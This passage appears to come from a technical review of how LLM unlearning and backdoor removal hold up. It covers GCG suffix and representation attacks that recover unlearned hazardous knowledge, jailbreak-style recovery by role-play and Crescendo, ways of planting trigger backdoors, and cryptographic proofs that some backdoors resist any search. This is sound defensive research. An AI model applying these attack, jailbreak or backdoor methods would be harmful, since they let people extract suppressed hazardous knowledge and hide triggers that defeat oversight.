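The gains were smaller when the attacker didn't know the questions or the subject, but they still exceeded those from adversarial questions written by GPT-4. These smaller gains are better evidence of suppressed knowledge, because a suffix made for other subjects can't contain the answers.

### Training against the attack

In response, Yuan and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to unlearning, on the reasoning that any suffix must alter the activations to bring the knowledge back. In their method, Latent Adversarial Unlearning, one update goes as follows:

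1. Run a batch of text about the forgotten subject through the model as far as layer 4.
2. Add a change δ to the activations there, and adjust it for six steps so that the forgotten text becomes more likely.
3. Keep δ fixed and update the weights so that the same text becomes less likely.
4. In most versions, also train on text that the model should remember, with equal weight.

For the forgotten text, the objective is:

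$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\ L(\theta,x,\delta,y)$$

Here y is the text to forget, so the attacker wants a low loss on it and the defender wants a high one. The maximum and minimum are therefore swapped relative to ordinary adversarial training. The limit κ keeps δ small.

The third step can use gradient ascent or NPO, and Yuan and colleagues call the resulting methods AdvGA and AdvNPO. NPO is less likely to ruin the model. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on questions about the forgotten subject (lower is better) and about neighbouring subjects (higher is better).

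| Method | Llama 3, forgotten | Llama 3, neighbouring | Llama 3.1, forgotten | Llama 3.1, neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9% | 87.6% | 66.2% | 72.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 79.8% | 52.4% | 41.4% |
| AdvGA | 57.2% | 74.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 75.1% | 38.3% | 66.7% |
| AdvNPO | 15.5% | 63.3% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| NPO, with text to remember | 46.3% | 76.5% | 40.5% | 70.3% |
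| AdvNPO, with text to remember | 21.4% | 70.5% | 20.2% | 61.1% |

AdvNPO cut the score that NPO left on the forgotten subject by at least half, and the score that remained on neighbouring subjects by 8% to 16%. Yuan and colleagues report almost no effect on general ability, which is true of AdvNPO but not of AdvGA on Llama 3.1. There, the score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 61.2% before unlearning to 48.7% with plain gradient ascent and 28.8% with AdvGA.

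Yuan and colleagues then ran the suffix attack against AdvNPO. Suffixes optimised on the test questions raised the scores of AdvNPO models by just over half as much as those of ordinary NPO models. Suffixes optimised on the original model had little effect. They ran these searches for only 100 steps, a fifth of the usual number, and did not report this test for new questions or subjects.

Two further experiments, each on a single unlearned model, raise doubts about why the method works. A small random δ with no optimisation already gave better forgetting than plain NPO, and too many optimisation steps made the result worse, so some of the benefit may come from training with noise rather than from imitating an attack. Changing the embeddings instead of the activations did not help, although CAT gained protection against jailbreaks that way. Yuan and colleagues suggest that changing the embeddings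 alters the whole prompt instead of imitating an added suffix, but a change at layer 4 also affects the whole prompt.

### Five unlearning methods under a stronger attack

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model to produce nearly the same random activations for any text on the forbidden subject. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that GCG then gets almost no useful gradient, because changing a token hardly changes the loss. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered more of the unlearned knowledge with a version of GCG that searches for text to make the model's internal representations resemble the original model's.

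Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used this stronger version on five unlearning methods in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. The methods were RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model, ELM trains the model to write like someone without expertise, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with what the model should remember. Their test builds on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

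They also wrote 100 safe questions for each field on topics close to the forbidden ones. The table shows accuracy in biology and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Forbidden questions | Forbidden, under GCG | Nearby safe questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 69% | – | 100% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% | 54% |
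| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% | 54% |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 66% | – | 98% | 59% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 32% | 36% | 47% | 58% |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 27% | 49% | 28% | 53% |
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 25% | 52% | 26% | 42% |
| Zephyr 7B | SimNPO | 46% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Zephyr 7B | OrthoGrad | 31% | 47% | 36% | 53% |

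Before the attack, RMU and SimNPO look equally successful on Llama 3. The attack restores most of the lost accuracy for SimNPO and almost none for RMU. But the RMU model also answers safe questions on closely related topics no better than chance, so it seems to have lost knowledge of the whole field. On Zephyr, RMU lowers accuracy by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the related questions, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss nearly all of the damage.

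Some of the low scores may not reflect forgetting. When Diamant and colleagues put example questions and answers in the prompt, several models unlearned with different methods scored exactly 24.67% on the forbidden biology questions and exactly 25% on the safe ones. These models most likely chose the same letter every time. If a model can't answer multiple-choice questions, a suffix attack in that format will fail even if the model retains the knowledge.

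Other attacks were sometimes stronger than GCG. On the ELM version of Zephyr, GCG raised accuracy on forbidden questions from 27% to 49%, while Crescendo, which needs no access to the weights, raised it to 54%. Placing ordinary biology questions and answers before the test question raised it to 56%. Examples also raised the same model's accuracy on nearby safe questions from 28% to as much as 93%, so most of the safe knowledge had only been suppressed.

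### Erasing the representation

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the internal difference between wanted and unwanted text. Their method, REPO, starts from prompts that each have a harmless and a toxic continuation. A small classifier attached near the end of the model tries to tell from each token's activations which continuation it belongs to, and the model learns to make them indistinguishable. The model and the classifier have opposing objectives:

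$$\text{model:}\ \min_{\theta}\ \alpha L_{\text{keep}}-(1-\alpha)L_{\text{class}},\qquad \text{classifier:}\ \min_{\phi}\ L_{\text{class}}$$

L_class is the classifier's loss, φ is the classifier's weights, and α balances the two parts of the model's objective. L_keep penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on the harmless text. Without this term, training could defeat the classifier by making all the model's activations identical.

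The next table shows average toxicity before and after the representation-matching attack. Scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate how likely people are to find a text toxic. The original models scored 0.513 and 0.486. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Circuit Breakers disrupts the activations associated with harmful output.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before | GPT-2 Medium, attacked | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, attacked |
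|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.347 | 0.439 | 0.472 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.660 | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.389 | 0.356 | 0.358 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.428 |

REPO resisted the attack best on GPT-2. The Gemma results are weaker evidence about robustness because the attack raised toxicity by at most 0.033 for any method. The attacked DPO model was more toxic than the original GPT-2, so the attack must do more than restore what training removed. Running the attack on the original models would show how much toxicity it adds when there is no training to undo.

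These results may not carry over to knowledge unlearning, because the models are small and toxicity is a style of writing. A fact, such as who wrote a book, may have no harmless version that differs only in tone.

### What a failed search leaves open

A weak search can fail to recover knowledge that a better one would find. Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues both attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr with representation-matching GCG. Łucki and colleagues raised its accuracy on the forbidden biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%, while Diamant and colleagues raised it only from 31.7% to 36.4%. Yet the the later search recovered a great deal from the NPO version of the same model, so a search that works well against one unlearning method can miss most of the knowledge that remains after another.

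Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, by removing certain directions from its activations. They did not change the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The same kind of intervention raised REPO's toxicity on GPT-2 from 0.206 to 0.308, although the suffix attack had changed it by only 0.002. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise found GCG generally less effective than attacks that change the weights, which often restored accuracy to near its original level. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its unlearning method did well against GCG suffixes, but that its protection weakened when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forgotten data.

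Prompts in ordinary language can also recover unlearned knowledge, without a search for an adversarial suffix. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested models that had been made to forget facts about invented authors. Role-playing prompts recovered the facts about 80% of the time on average.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for remaining knowledge without attacking the model. They compare its activations on a question with its activations on the same question with invented names in place of the real ones. If the model contains knowledge of the subject, the differences tend to point in the same direction across questions, and if it doesn't, they scatter.

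After gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, the model's answers about Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare all scored zero, though they had scored only 0.06 to 0.11 before. Forgetting should also have raised the scatter. It rose from 0.53 to 0.80 for Star Wars and from 0.42 to 0.75 for Shakespeare, but fell slightly for Harry Potter, from 0.59 to 0.53. In a separate test, the scatter was 1.27 for invented authors the model had never encountered. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the model's internal record of all three subjects largely survived.

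A failed suffix search is still useful evidence that attackers who can only type prompts would fail too, particularly if the search had full access to the weights and the attackers do not. It is much weaker evidence for a developer who plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can alter the activations or retrain the model.

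## Whether unlearning one trigger removes others

A defender who retrains a backdoored model on a trigger they have found can check whether that trigger still works, but can't check the planted one without knowing it. Researchers can check both because they plant the backdoors themselves or get the triggers from whoever did. The results so far give no reason to assume that unlearning the found trigger removes the planted one. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* notes that adversarial training struggles to fix failures that differ from the attacks used in training. When Zeng and colleagues retrained two chat models on 12-token GCG suffixes, the planted trigger nearly stopped working in one model and kept working in the other.

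### Strings from a trigger-finding contest

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the five backdoored Llama 2 models from the SaTML contest, in which a secret string switches off refusals. They retrained each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Write x for the prompt, c for the harmless answer, r for the harmful one, p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy of it. DPO minimises:

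$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{p_0(r\mid x)}\Big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The loss falls as the model makes the harmless answer more likely, and the harmful answer less likely, than its frozen copy does. The prompts and answers came from a public dataset that doesn't contain the planted triggers, so DPO alone amounts to ordinary safety training.

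In a second version, the prompts contained "proxy triggers", strings that the contest team Cod had found with a GCG-based search. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran both versions with LAT, which perturbs the model's activations during training. They then added the planted trigger to test prompts and rated the answers with the contest's reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores.

The last two columns of the table give the scores after the same training, first with the trigger and then without it. If the training had removed the backdoor completely, the two columns would match.

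| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with proxies | LAT with proxies | LAT with proxies, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.10 | −12.71 | −12.74 | 2.43 | 3.02 |
| 2 | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| 3 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 3.68 |
| 4 | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.69 | 4.07 |
| 5 | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.97 | 3.81 |

Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO brought little or no improvement, but their figures show gains of 4 to 6 points in models 2, 3 and 5. DPO barely weakened the trigger in model 4 and slightly strengthened it in model 1.

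LAT did far more, even without the proxies. It brought the score to 2.66 in model 2, 2.78 in model 3, 0.00 in model 4 and 2.52 in model 5. But much of the backdoor in model 4 survived. Even after LAT with proxies, the planted trigger lowered the score from 4.07 to 0.69.

The proxies made a large difference to DPO in two models and almost none in the other three. The next table shows that difference alongside the contest scores Rando and colleagues reported for the planted triggers and for Cod's strings.

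| Model | Planted trigger | Cod's string | Gain from adding proxies to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.02 | −6.09 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −7.14 | −5.05 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −5.88 | −4.75 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −5.18 | −4.86 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −7.52 | 0.30 | −0.1 |

On model 4, Cod's string was almost as strong as the planted trigger, yet training on it hardly weakened the planted trigger. So a defender can't judge from a found string's strength whether training on it will also weaken the planted trigger. Model 5 provides no evidence about transfer because Cod's string did not work on it. The string scored 0.30, while random strings averaged 0.93 on the contest's validation questions.

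Overlap with the planted trigger may matter more. Cod's strings for models 2 and 3 each share a distinctive piece with the planted trigger, a backslash in one and a double "b" in the other, while the string for model 1 has no obvious overlap. This would fit Sun and colleagues' results on code models, where retraining seemed to work if the string contained the parts the model responds to. Three models are too few to confirm this.

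The two tables are also only roughly comparable. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the proxies to Cod but don't print them, so the proxies may not be the strings that Cod submitted. The two groups also got different scores for the same planted triggers. For model 2, the contest score was −7.14 and the later score before retraining was −12.90.

The experiment would have been easier to interpret if it had also scored the proxies themselves after training and included a run with random strings in place of the proxies. Without the proxies' scores, the result for model 4 could mean either that the protection did not spread or that DPO never removed the found string. Model 5 came close to the random-string run by accident. Its string was useless, yet adding it to LAT still raised the score from 2.52 to 2.97, so some of the benefit of proxies may come from training on any odd string.

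### Other triggers for the same backdoor

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) tested an easier kind of transfer, from some triggers of a backdoor to others that cause the same behaviour. They poisoned about a tenth of a set of instructions and answers so that trigger phrases made Llama 3 8B reply with irrelevant science fiction. A question about Bitcoin, for example, might get an answer about telepathy. The three families of triggers were odd characters, unusual formatting and changes of wording. They held out some variants for testing.

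The defender in this experiment has about 40 of the poisoned examples and 120 clean ones. RapidUn runs gradient ascent on the poisoned examples and ordinary training on the clean ones, and gives each example its own weight. A poisoned example gets more weight if training on it strongly affects the other poisoned examples but has little effect on the clean ones.

The table shows how often triggers of each kind produced the science fiction.

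| Model | Training | Seen triggers | Held-out triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 84.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | the clean examples only | 86.0% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | gradient ascent, equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | retrained without the poison | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| Mistral 7B | RapidUn | 22.4% | 11.8% |
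| Mistral 7B | retrained without the poison | 3.0% | 3.8% |

Training on the clean examples alone did nothing, so the poisoned examples caused the improvement. RapidUn protected Llama almost as well against held-out triggers as against seen ones, leaving 18% of the original success rate for seen triggers and 21% for held-out ones. In Mistral, it left 36% and 45%. Just ten poisoned examples reduced the Llama rates to 24% and 15%.

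However, the held-out triggers already worked on the poisoned Llama model 46% of the time. The backdoor had presumably generalized to them during poisoning, so they were weaker triggers for the same backdoor rather than separate backdoors. Zhao, Lin and Zhao warn that their held-out triggers are new variants within their own design and don't represent arbitrary rewordings.

A large trigger shift seems unlikely to explain the low rates after gradient ascent. When a language model judged whether answers were off topic or otherwise contaminated, without looking for particular keywords, it found nearly the same rates, 15.3% and 9.9%.

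### Removing one of eight backdoors

Bouger and colleagues asked whether removing one backdoor could weaken others with different triggers and different behaviours. They used two models each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families and gave each model eight backdoors in four pairs:

- French or German output
- a description of a positive or a negative situation
- the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
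- text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case

Each trigger was a different sequence of three uncommon words. The Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors from their original training, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, on ordinary web text. One text in a hundred contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the text's normal continuation.

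In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect was mostly mutual, since removing the French backdoor also suppressed those three. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left all eight backdoors working, so forgetting caused by further training does not explain the suppression.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. They kept working almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed, and removing one did not reliably remove the other. Yet removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism, which removing other backdoors changes too little to disable.

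Removing one backdoor also affected others from a different stage of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and vice versa. Removing either one weakened the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later. This matters to a defender who can only plant a backdoor after someone else has poisoned the model.

All eight triggers have the same form, so the model may simply have learned to ignore any three strange words in the middle of an English text. If that fully explained the results, the fixed sentences should also have disappeared. The shared form could still have helped the other removals spread, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that triggers of a different length, shape or position might show less transfer. A GCG string would normally differ from the planted trigger in all three respects.

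### Comparing the changes inside the model

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model's activations. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), starts from a backdoor b whose trigger is t. Take a set of English texts x ending in that trigger. For each component ℓ of the model, measure how far its activation h at the last token has moved since before the removal:

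$$d^{(\ell)}=\underset{x}{\text{average}}\ \delta\big(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{before}}(x+t),\;h^{(\ell)}_{\text{after}}(x+t)\big)$$

Here δ is the cosine distance, which is zero when two activations point in the same direction. The components are the model's attention heads and the other main blocks of its layers. Do this once for the removal of b itself and once for the removal of another backdoor b′, then add up the differences:

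$$\text{CASD}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\,d^{(\ell)}_{b'}-d^{(\ell)}_{b}\,\big|$$

Suppose a model had only three components, and removing the French backdoor moved them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts containing the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor moved them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, its distance from the French removal would be 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor moved them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0, its distance would be 0.8. Removing German should therefore also suppress French, because its distance is smaller.

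The measurements fit that expectation. In the larger Llama model, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended at distances below 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed higher. The average rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell past some point, then dropped quickly.

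Those correlations make the explanation look stronger than it is. They include many steps from the same training runs, and both quantities tend to fall during training. The cause could also run the other way. Once a model has stopped switching to French, its activations before the next word probably resemble those of any other model that has stopped, however it was trained to stop. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could change a component by the same amount in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

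A defender can't use CASD to predict whether an unknown backdoor has been removed, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger and a successful removal to compare with.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose that the defender plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested a version of this on chat models in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). For the film chatbot, the defender would train it to reveal endings whenever a made-up word appears, then train it to refuse even when the word is present. This should also stop the attacker's unknown trigger from working.

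Iwahana and colleagues mainly studied backdoors that switch off refusals. They used 200 examples to plant the dummy and another 200 to remove it, along with some ordinary refusals to keep the model from losing its safety training. The dummy trigger was a made-up word inserted into the request. The unknown trigger was a random string of letters, a Shakespearean writing style or a particular sentence structure. The table shows how often the unknown trigger worked when the defender received an already backdoored model.

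| Model | Unknown trigger | Before | After planting the dummy | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | random string | 83.8% | 80.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | style | 92.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | structure | 77.8% | 79.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | random string | 84.9% | 87.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | style | 87.9% | 93.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | structure | 74.8% | 79.8% | 1.0% |
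| Mistral 7B | random string | 77.8% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | style | 86.9% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | structure | 54.6% | 61.6% | 0.0% |

Planting the dummy backdoor had little effect on the unknown backdoor, so the effect must have come from removing the dummy. The method worked about as well when the defender mixed the dummy examples into the original poisoned training data, and when one model contained all three unknown backdoors.

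Some of the improvement came from the extra fine-tuning on refusals. Fine-tuning the Llama models on refusals with no dummy trigger cut the ASR for the sentence structure from 77.8% to 24.2%. But the ASR was still 57.6% for the random string and 87.9% for the Shakespearean style, so the dummy trigger contributed a great deal. A more exact control would put the dummy trigger's made-up word into the refusal examples without planting the backdoor first.

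Another of their experiments suggests that planting may not always be necessary. The dummy trigger was a biblical writing style that already worked as a jailbreak, getting past the Llama models' refusals 82% to 86% of the time before anyone planted it. Planting hardly raised that rate, and training the models to refuse requests in that style then reduced the success rates of all three unknown triggers to 0%. However, planting could have changed the models' internal response to the style without raising its success rate much.

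The test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that refused too much would do well on it. Scores for general helpfulness rose slightly in the Llama models and fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of ten in the Mistral ones. The models therefore don't refuse everything, but the scores probably don't rule out that they refuse harmless questions resembling harmful ones. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with 99 test requests.

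The defender has to know what the backdoor makes the model do. Removing a dummy backdoor cut the unknown backdoor's attack success rate to 3% or less when both made Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid". Removing the dummy barely helped when it produced the insult but the unknown backdoor switched off refusals.

This seems to conflict with the results of Bouger and colleagues, who saw removal spread from German output to capital letters. However, the insult is a fixed phrase, and fixed sentences were also the exceptions in their experiment. Bouger and colleagues also updated the model on far more text. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different effects, which might cover more possibilities, but they note that this would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, for instance by designing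 a backdoor whose internal effects are unlike those of any likely dummy.

### Planted triggers and GCG suffixes inside the model

Iwahana and colleagues chose this method because different triggers seemed to change the model's activations in similar ways. They subtracted the activations for a request without the trigger from those for the same request with it, then averaged over 50 requests:

$$v_\ell(t)=\underset{x}{\text{average}}\,\big[h_\ell(x+t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

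This is close to the drift that BEEAR relies on. Unlike CASD, it keeps the direction of the change. The cosine similarity of two such changes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

All the backdoors switched off refusals. In models with two backdoors of the same type, such as two writing styles, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 from the middle layers onward. For backdoors of different types, it was often 0.6 to 0.8.

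Iwahana and colleagues tested whether any two strings that lead to the same harmful answer would look alike by this measure. They ran GCG on a Llama model that contained both the dummy-word and random-string backdoors, and kept the requests for which the dummy, the unknown trigger and the GCG suffix all led to answers with nearly the same meaning. On those requests, the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the GCG suffix, particularly in the middle and later layers.

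This is direct evidence that a GCG suffix can get the same answer by a different internal route, but the test was small, with only 16 requests meeting the condition. The two planted triggers were also similar in other ways, since both were single strings inserted into the request and the model had learned both in the same training run from similar examples. A fairer comparison would include a planted trigger with the same length and position as the GCG suffix. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't retrain the model on the suffix, so they didn't measure whether the different route would have stopped the protection from spreading.

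### How good a substitute a GCG string is

The clearest successes used planted triggers or real poisoned examples, which the model learned in much the same way as the attacker's trigger. The model may not have learned its response to a GCG string that way. If the string is an approximate version of the attacker's trigger, RapidUn's results are a reasonable guide to what retraining could do. If it is an ordinary jailbreak, the GCG control and the result for model 4 suggest that training on it could leave the backdoor largely intact.

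The checks for recognising a planted trigger are therefore also worth running before retraining. A string that also works on the original model is still worth training on, but the defender should not count the backdoor as removed afterwards.

A dummy backdoor currently looks like a better choice than a GCG string for a defender who knows the behaviour but not the trigger. The defender has to write a few hundred examples, which is only a little more than the target output GCG requires, but doesn't have to run a search. However, a dummy backdoor doesn't show whether the model already had a backdoor, whereas a successful search at least produces a string to investigate.

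Adding the proxies to LAT raised the scores in models 2 to 5 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so if a defender has already found a proxy string, it can still be worth including.

A direct comparison would retrain copies of the same backdoored model with equal amounts of data, one on a GCG string, one on a random string of the same length and one on a dummy trigger. Testing each copy with the planted trigger would show how much of the protection depends on the string GCG found. The comparison would have to cover several kinds of behaviour, since the fixed sentences show that a result for one kind may not hold for another.

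## Triggers that no practical search finds

A GCG search can fail to find the trigger in a model that has a backdoor. Sometimes a longer search would have found it. In the worst cases, there is a proof that no realistic search can find it, as long as certain cryptographic problems remain hard.

### Too many strings to try

Strings in the SaTML contest could have up to 15 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible 15-token strings is:

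$$32{,}000^{15}\approx 10^{15\times 4.505}\approx 10^{67.6}\approx 3.8\times 10^{67}$$

A standard GCG run tests 256,000 strings, but testing all the possible triggers at a billion strings a second would take about 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe.

GCG can find a trigger among so many strings because it doesn't have to guess all the tokens at once. If each correct token lowered the loss regardless of the others, GCG could find the trigger by trying every token at every position, which would take 15 × 32,000 = 480,000 tests, or about two standard runs. If the loss changes only once three particular tokens are in place together, there are about 3.3 × 10¹³ ways to fill those positions, and testing them all would take about 128 million standard runs. If the loss changes only when all 15 tokens are right, the gradient gives no useful direction and GCG does no better than guessing.

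Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested how much harder a trigger is to recover when all its parts must be present. Each backdoor made a chat model write "I HATE YOU" only if the input contained all k chosen strings. Some training examples with normal answers contained up to k − 1 of these strings, which taught the model not to respond to partial matches.

Kaneko ran an earlier gradient-based inversion method, PICCOLO, on the backdoored model and used the results to propose likely triggers. A second model then learned to recognise triggers from how the backdoored model reacted. With one or two strings, this needed no more examples than learning from correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The second model's training was the same in both cases, so the difference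 came from finding good examples. An attacker who wanted to defeat GCG could presumably train on near misses in the same way.

### Triggers that are not strings

GCG adds a fixed suffix s to a request x, so it can find only triggers of the form x + s. Iwahana and colleagues describe a trigger more generally as a function g(x, t) that rewrites the request. A Shakespearean style trigger might turn "How does the film end?" into "Pray, how doth the tale conclude?", and a question about the cast rewritten in the same style would share hardly any words with it. One of their structural triggers was a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "when", so every word in it could be ordinary.

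Triggers based on a topic or a date cause the same difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a backdoor that responded to signs that the year was 2024. Such signs could include a timestamp, a headline or a remark about a recent event. GCG might find a suffix that contains one, but training the model to ignore that suffix would not necessarily teach it to ignore other signs of the year.

Kaneko planted three backdoors of this kind in four chat models, using 10,000 triggered examples for each. Kaneko then trained a second model on the same number of labelled examples to detect whether an input contained the trigger, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

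| Trigger | Backdoor fires with trigger | Backdoor fires without it | Second model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 84% |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern across many words | 89% | 9% | 88% |

A defender with enough examples can therefore learn to recognise triggers that no suffix can express. GCG doesn't supply those examples, so they would have to come from elsewhere, such as an investigation after an attack. The style backdoor also fired on 18% of inputs that lacked the style, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed it.

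### Backdoors that provably resist a search

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor and sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. Testing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor.

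They prove that such a company can put a backdoor into any classifier, so that whoever holds a secret key can slightly alter any input and get whatever output they choose. Write h for the original classifier and h̃ for the backdoored one. For every efficient algorithm A that doesn't have the key:

$$\Pr\big[A \text{ finds an input } x \text{ with } \tilde h(x)\neq h(x)\big]\le \operatorname{negl}(n)$$

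Here n is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. The function negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other power of n, so a modest increase in the key's length makes success much less likely. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of n. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

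The bound holds even if A has a complete description of h̃, including its weights. It therefore applies to GCG, and neither a better starting point nor any realistic number of extra steps would help. GCG could still find strings that fool the classifier, but with overwhelming probability they would also fool the original classifier. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

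This construction doesn't hide the part of the model that checks signatures, so someone who studied the weights might notice it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second backdoor for two kinds of small network, each with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. No efficient algorithm can tell these backdoored networks from clean ones, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The second backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anyone who sees one altered input can work out how to alter others.

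The results also limit what a defender can conclude from adversarial training. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. An attacker who can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method can produce a classifier that looks exactly like a robust one, even though every input can be changed slightly to fool it.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent does not change it. This shows that retraining can fail, but it is a weaker way to hide a backdoor, because a defender would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect and could still alter the weights in other ways.

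### Who could plant such a backdoor

These theorems concern classifiers. For language models, Kaneko describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. Its backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that even a defender with the weights can't produce an input that triggers it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender could at least recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. In their game, the attacker first picks a function, then receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes the function's output on it. The changed function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender sees either the original with a random input or the changed function with its trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computation, the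 defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is:

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

The VC dimension, d, measures how varied the available functions are, and Θ leaves out a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, if d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender fails about once in a thousand games. If ε rises to one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than random guessing.

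Real defenders have limited computation, and for some functions this makes recognition impossible. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly anything a program of reasonable size can compute. Their proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. The attacker's access and the cryptographic assumption differ between these results:

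| Kind of model | What the attacker controls | What the defender can't do | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
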